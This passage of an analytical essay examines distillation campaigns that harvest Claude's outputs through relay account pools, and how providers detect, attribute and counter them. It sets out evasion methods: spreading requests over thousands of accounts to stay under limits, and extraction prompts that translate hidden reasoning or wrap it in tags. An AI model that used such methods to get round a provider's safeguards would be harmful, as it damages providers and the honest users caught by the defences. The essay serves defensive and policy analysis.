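The February totals show why limits on single accounts fail. About 16.5 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is roughly 690 per account. Even if all of them fell within one month, that would be 23 a day, and a limit low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary programmers. The average also hides large differences. Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 each. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report differ even more. (Anthropic calls Z.AI by its Chinese name, Zhipu.)

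| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Z.AI, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |

The last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures, assuming for Z.AI that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts. A limit of 200 requests a day would have caught Z.AI, and Alibaba at its peak, but missed Moonshot and Xiaomi. But Alibaba could have stayed within that limit by using 15,000 accounts, fewer than the 20,000 that one relay network ran at once.

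Grouping accounts by what they ask can also miss distillation that uses real customers' prompts, since these cover whatever the customers wanted. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training, and Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic believes the Chinese military employed, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance records of a single person, but the records had gone to Claude.

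Distillation from bought logs is even harder to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. This is much better evidence of a market for logs than the forum posts that Lenhard quotes. Ordinary users wrote those prompts, so the requests contain no sign of distillation. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation pipeline, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

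### What a detector's mistakes cost

In a hypothetical example, a provider has found 20,000 relay accounts, 400 of which carry distillation. Its detector catches 360 of those 400 (90%) and wrongly flags 196 of the other 19,600 (1%), so about 65% of its 556 flags are correct.

The same detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million lawful accounts. If the provider ran it on all accounts at once, only 360 of 10,556 flags (3.4%) would be correct. The detector is useful mainly because the provider has already found the relays.

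The 196 errors matter little if the provider only wants to ban relay accounts, because those accounts break its terms whether or not they carry distillation. The exception is an account that runs on a stolen key, since it belongs to a victimized company that needs a new key rather than a ban. The errors matter far more in an accusation against an AI developer, because more than a third of the flagged accounts would be carrying other people's traffic. Suspending honest customers is even worse, because they lose a service they paid for and no distillation is stopped.

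杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the defences Anthropic announced in October, which is lower than the hypothetical rate in the example. At 0.1%, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 20 relay accounts and 1,000 lawful ones.

The effect of a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on whether it applies to accounts or to requests. If it applies to requests and the errors are independent, a programmer who makes 200 requests a day has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also charge for lawful requests that it blocks. The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Large companies and teams that test models send long runs of similar prompts, and SecureWorld warns that detectors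 may mistake them for distillers.

The example also makes detection too easy by putting all the distillation in 400 accounts. A relay that spreads every customer's requests over the whole pool would leave a little distillation traffic in each of the 20,000 accounts, and no single account would look unusual. The provider would then have to group requests by content before examining the accounts.

### Who ordered it?

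In February, Anthropic said it had attributed all three campaigns with high confidence. It cited internet addresses, infrastructure, request metadata (information that travels with a prompt, such as which program sent it) and, in some cases, observations by industry partners. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product roadmap.

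Anthropic has not published the addresses, the metadata, the matched profiles or the partners' names. Its September report lists domains and an internet address for a network of fake dating apps, but nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. It has reason to withhold these details because publishing a detection method helps people avoid it. Without them, outsiders must judge for themselves how useful each type of evidence would remain when traffic passes through a relay.

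IP addresses are poor evidence of who a relay's customer is, because the provider sees the address of the relay's server instead of the customer's. One of the two main account pools that Anthropic ties to Alibaba used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. Some accounts in the other pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking a pool to one company does not show that the company sent all of the pool's requests.

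Metadata is stronger evidence when it gets through the relay, because an ordinary reseller has no obvious reason to insert details that match a senior Moonshot employee. But relays can remove metadata, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that some aggregators disguise it automatically. Metadata also identifies a person without showing what they are using the model for. Engineers at Chinese labs use Claude for everyday coding, so the matching metadata has to be on the distillation requests themselves, not just on other traffic in the same pool.

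A relay does little to hide the timing of traffic, but timing is weak evidence when ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models. A relay that changes its default model can switch many of them at once. The MiniMax match would be more convincing if Anthropic had predicted the product from the traffic before MiniMax announced it. Anthropic has not said whether it did.

Observations from other labs and cloud companies help most if those companies reached the same conclusion independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators with them. A company that finds those indicators on its own platform has confirmed that the same operator uses it too, but not who that operator works for.

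The content of the requests is probably the best evidence, because a relay has to pass it on mostly intact for the customer to get a useful answer. The September report describes the rule DeepSeek used to choose which customers' requests to forward, and why Z.AI employees abandoned one Claude model for another. Anthropic does not explain how it knows this. The most likely source is code and discussion that the labs' own engineers put into Claude, which would be much better evidence than a shared address.

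The report's claim about MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic says that MiniMax runs a relay through a shell company, and infers that the relay is meant to collect training data, partly because it sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so any relay has good reason to leave them out. The concealed ownership is stronger evidence, though Anthropic has published no records of it.

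Attribution also affects the totals. The figures in Anthropic's June letter work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day for Alibaba. The September report gives over 151 million between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. Alibaba may have sent more traffic, or Anthropic may have linked more of the existing traffic to it. The totals also leave out any developer that Anthropic could not identify. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it attributes activity "where the evidence allows", so the developers it names may be those that were least successful at hiding their activity.

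## Countermeasures and why relays persist

A provider that cannot identify the developer behind a campaign can still make the campaign harder to run. It can refuse certain customers, close accounts, or change its prices or what the model returns. Most of these measures also affect people who have nothing to do with distillation, and some push those people towards relays.

### Rules about who may hold an account

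Until September 2025, a Chinese company could access Claude through a subsidiary in a country that Anthropic serves. Anthropic then barred any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region, wherever the business operates. Among honest users, the rule most affects people who work for a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company and have no part in training models.

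Companies also reached Claude without relays. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that Ant Group and ByteDance used overseas entities and cloud services. *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (新智元, 2026) reports that some employers paid for accounts their staff had opened in their own names, and that the largest firms rarely use relays because they do not want to expose their code and business plans. The ownership rule therefore mostly affects access that doesn't go through relays. If it cuts engineers off from the access their employers used to provide, it may even bring relays new customers.

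Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked selected users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Certain uses of Claude or signs of abuse trigger the request. Unauthorised resale can also trigger it under the policy that took effect on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

An identity check confirms who opened an account but not who sends requests through it, so its main effect on a relay is to make each account more expensive. Suppose a verified identity costs an extra $30. Qian reports that iris scans sold for slightly less than that in an earlier black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes. On an account with $5 of free credit, the check would add $6 to the cost of each dollar of usage, which would make collecting free credits pointless. On a $200 subscription that yields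 $1,400 of usage, it would add about 2 cents per dollar, so checking every new account would barely affect the supply from subscriptions.

Sellers have circumvented the checks, and the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, Alibaba's, came after the checks began. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* dates it to between May and July. The checks did not keep Alibaba out, though nobody knows how large the campaign would have been without them.

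Some people lost their accounts after passing the checks. One subscriber reported being approved on October 31, reviewed again on November 12 and then losing the account. Others kept their access after showing Chinese passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes similar complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. By November 12 it had not published totals for checks or closures, so outsiders cannot estimate how often it makes mistakes.

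A passport or bank card doesn't reliably show where its holder lives. In July, 新智元 wrote that Anthropic was blocking cards issued in China. By late October, according to 钛媒体's *Claude封号简史*, Claude's payment page offered UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and listed China as a billing region. An obvious reason to offer both would be to serve Chinese customers living abroad.

Identity checks can also hurt people who have never used Claude. Qian warns that criminals can reuse the faces collected to defeat these checks, for example to open fraudulent bank accounts, and leave the people pictured to deal with the consequences.

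In February, Anthropic announced tougher verification for people applying for accounts through education, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had most often used. This should reduce the supply of discounted access. The burden falls on students, independent researchers and very new companies, who tend to have the least paperwork to show. Anthropic did not say how many applicants it refused, and the Alibaba campaign came after this measure too.

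### Closing accounts

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. Speed matters because relays replace accounts easily. At its peak, Alibaba sent about 860 exchanges per account per day. At that pace, an account that lasts two hours yields about 70 exchanges, so sustaining 3 million a day would take roughly 42,000 new accounts daily, rather than 3,500 lasting ones. An operator could send more exchanges through each account, but heavier use is easier to spot. However, the two-hour figure describes only the fastest bans, and the median lifetime of a distillation account would be much more informative.

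Fast bans also make identity checks more effective. If Anthropic closes the $200 subscription from the earlier example after $140 of usage, the reseller has paid $230, including $30 for the identity. That is $1.64 per dollar of usage, which is more than the official price. Refunds are fair to customers banned by mistake, but if Anthropic refunds this subscription, the reseller loses only the $30, or 21 cents per dollar of usage. 钛媒体 describes a user who got an automatic refund when Anthropic closed a new account a minute after payment.

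Bans can look erratic from outside. Anthropic closed that user's old account, then the new one, and finally restored the old one with an apology. The user resubscribed over the same connection, with the same card. Another person lost a paid account they had held for more than a year because the system classified them as under 18. Both were in China, where Anthropic does not allow use of Claude, but lawful customers are subject to the same system.

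A third user recovered an account on appeal and concluded that only relays were safe. This result is perverse because a customer who moves to a relay becomes harder for Anthropic to identify and gives the relay money and conversations.

Banning accounts also costs the provider revenue. Customers that Anthropic identified as breaking its policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). These figures cover every kind of violation, so the relays' share could be much smaller, but the potential loss of revenue gives any provider a reason to enforce its rules slowly.

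### Removing the discount

Providers create part of the relays' discount themselves, through free credits and flat-price plans. They could withhold free credit until a customer has verified a payment method or an identity, but this would deter some people who only want to try the API.

Flat plans are harder to fix. If the provider tightened the limits so that a $200 plan yielded $400 of usage instead of $1,400, a reseller's cost per dollar of usage would rise from 14 cents to 50 cents, and subscribers who use less than $400 would not notice. Only a limit of $200 would remove the reseller's price advantage, and then heavy users would have no reason to subscribe.

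Some changes Anthropic made for other reasons also affect this gap. It announced higher usage limits for Claude alongside a deal for more computing capacity from SpaceX. On any flat plan that the increase covers, both honest subscribers and resellers get more usage for their money. Lower API prices have the opposite effect on the gap, because they reduce what a plan's usage would cost if bought by the token. Anthropic said new model pricing and contractual discounts cut its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

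### Making the outputs less useful

Restricting what Claude reveals is the measure aimed most directly at distillation. To test how much full reasoning traces help, Anthropic trained models on Claude Opus 4.8's outputs. According to 许, a model trained on the full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore lowered the copy's score by 8.6 percentage points, but a developer with only the summaries could still train a capable model.

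Anthropic has since made the traces harder to recover. API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which blocks one way of repeatedly probing for hidden reasoning. Older models cannot read newer models' traces, and only the organisation that made the original request can use Sonnet 5.5's traces. A two-stage classifier screens for extraction attempts, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Accounts with repeated attempts face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

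Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that these methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This is the best result Anthropic has published for any countermeasure, but it is the company's own estimate and is described as a reduction in reasoning data. A relay can still pass on finished code and ordinary answers. It would also help to know how much of the remaining extraction comes from accounts opened before August 31, since the editing rule does not cover them.

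The new restrictions occasionally blocked users wrongly and forced some lawful developers to update their software. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of distillation traffic and gave up "meaningful" revenue. Within four hours of the methods being published, a Chinese AI blogger was presenting the post as a guide to avoiding bans.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the stolen data less valuable. This worries honest users more than a block would, because they would notice a failed request and could complain, but they may rely on a subtly worse answer without knowing it. Chinese developers' quality checks may catch the alteration, so honest users are the most likely to miss it.

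### Closing the same door at every company

A distiller who finds Claude too difficult to distill can turn to GPT or Gemini. Anthropic gives this as its reason for urging other developers and platforms to build similar defences, and it shares technical indicators with them. When one company discovers an account pool, sharing indicators helps the others, but a wrong indicator can shut an innocent customer out of several services at once.

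OpenAI and Google have described the same problem. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February statement to the House Select Committee on China, in which OpenAI said DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways" and got around its restrictions through third-party routers that disguised where requests came from. OpenAI asked for more intelligence sharing and common defensive practices. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported similar attempts against Gemini and said such attacks had increased over the preceding year. These statements support Anthropic's account of the method, but they offer little evidence of which defences work because, as Just Security presents them, neither includes before-and-after figures.

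### What governments can reach

In a memo of April 23, 2026, the White House warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese entities using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The memo gave the labs' complaint official support, but the government can act against a relay only if the relay has broken a law, and writers disagree about whether relays do. 新智元 says that using Claude through these channels breaks no country's law, only Anthropic's terms, so the company can only close the account. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, Lawfare, 2026) calls the resale illegal and argues that Washington already has the tools to go after the sellers.

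How clearly US law applies to a relay probably depends on how the relay gets its access. The law clearly covers paying with stolen cards and entering a company's cloud account with stolen keys. It is least clear when someone buys a subscription honestly and shares it against the provider's terms, which looks mainly like a breach of contract. Accounts opened with false details fall in between. Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, may fit campaigns that used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. It considers trade-secret charges less certain because whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets is a new question. With either charge, prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China.

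Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. This is a strong objection to the claim that training on outputs is itself wrong, but a much weaker one to charges over stolen cards or false identities, which don't depend on what the buyer did with the answers.

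Export controls can cover access to a model, but the one attempt in 2026 was very blunt. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

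Just Security proposes a more gradual approach, starting with adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Listing can make it harder for a company to buy chips, but the company can still use a relay with only an API key and an account balance. The case of Z.AI suggests that listing would do little about relays. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025, and the company was still among those accused of distillation in 2026.

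A Just Security article proposes a presidential order that would let the Treasury freeze the assets of individual researchers and of the proxy operators who supplied the fraudulent accounts. These sanctions would give hosting companies and payment services a strong reason to drop a named operator. But someone would first have to identify the operator, and most of the services that Zhang and colleagues studied had no transparent owner. A Lawfare analysis of Chinese open-source AI argues more broadly that export listings, sanctions and prosecutions do not reduce demand while Chinese cities compete to subsidise AI developers.

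China could also close relays under its own law. Providing an AI service there without registration and a security assessment is illegal, but Qian finds that most relays skip both without punishment and that the government has little interest in keeping its developers away from American models. The risk of punishment grows with the size of the business, which gives operators a reason to stay small and leaves providers with many relays to find.

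### Is it worth raising the cost?

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users. It makes access harder, which creates a profitable market for anyone who can make it easier again. China's internet filtering created such a market for VPN sellers, and Qian sees the same pattern in each restriction that American AI companies have added, from regional blocks and phone verification to live selfies. The resulting market also serves people with harmful intentions, since a terrorist could hide behind the same relay as a student who wants to write code.

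Sellers who help customers evade controls still charge for it, and a control that makes distillation slower and more expensive may be worthwhile even if some distillation continues. Just Security estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so postponing a data collection campaign by two months would be a substantial gain for AI developers.

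This reply works better for some controls than for others. If the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba cost 10 cents each, the campaign cost about $15 million. Doubling the price would add another $15 million, which Alibaba could easily afford, but many students would give up or switch to a Chinese model. Measures that make accounts more expensive therefore drive away ordinary customers first. This weakens the account pools by reducing their income and cover traffic, but it is an indirect way to stop a large company.

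Output controls, which restrict what the model reveals, can raise the distiller's costs. If they reduce the usable reasoning traces from a given number of requests by 90% to 99%, each remaining trace costs 10 to 100 times as much, provided the distiller pays for the failed attempts, which distillers using stolen accounts do not. Qian's argument is therefore persuasive about regional blocks and identity checks, but much weaker against output controls.

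### A price test

Effective access controls should raise the price of genuine access, but advertised prices show no such rise. Qian's usual price did not change between 2025 and May 2026, despite the ownership rule and the first identity checks. In October, the headline of 안's column still put the price at 10% of the official rate.

But a relay under pressure may cut quality instead of raising its price. Let *q* be the quoted price per dollar of usage, *k* the number of tokens the relay charges for divided by the number the provider would count, and *g* the share of the usage that really comes from the advertised model. If the substitute answers are worth nothing to the buyer, the price of genuine access is

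*qk*/*g*.

Suppose a relay quotes 14 cents per dollar of usage, charges for 1.5 times the real number of tokens, and sends 40% of the work to a cheaper model. The buyer then pays 35 cents per dollar of genuine usage. If the relay did neither of these things a year earlier, its real price is now two and a half times as high, while its advertised price is the same.

A provider or an independent laboratory could measure this by making small test purchases from the same group of relays every month, comparing token counts with the official API, and using fingerprinting to check which model answered. It should also record how long each relay stays down after a wave of bans and how soon it delivers a newly launched model, because evasion causes buyers delays as well as expense. Relays that close during the study must stay in the results, with any lost balance counted as part of the price.

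The price of genuine Claude could still rise for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's controls, such as a popular new model. Testing GPT and Gemini at the same relays would help separate these causes. If Anthropic's stricter rules work, genuine Claude should become more expensive relative to the other two.

Stolen supply needs a separate comparison because thieves pay almost nothing for access, regardless of how the provider changes its plans or identity checks. If the real price rose at relays charging around 14 cents but stayed flat at those charging 2 cents, the likely explanation would be that the controls had worked on shared subscriptions and free credits, but theft was still supplying the rest.
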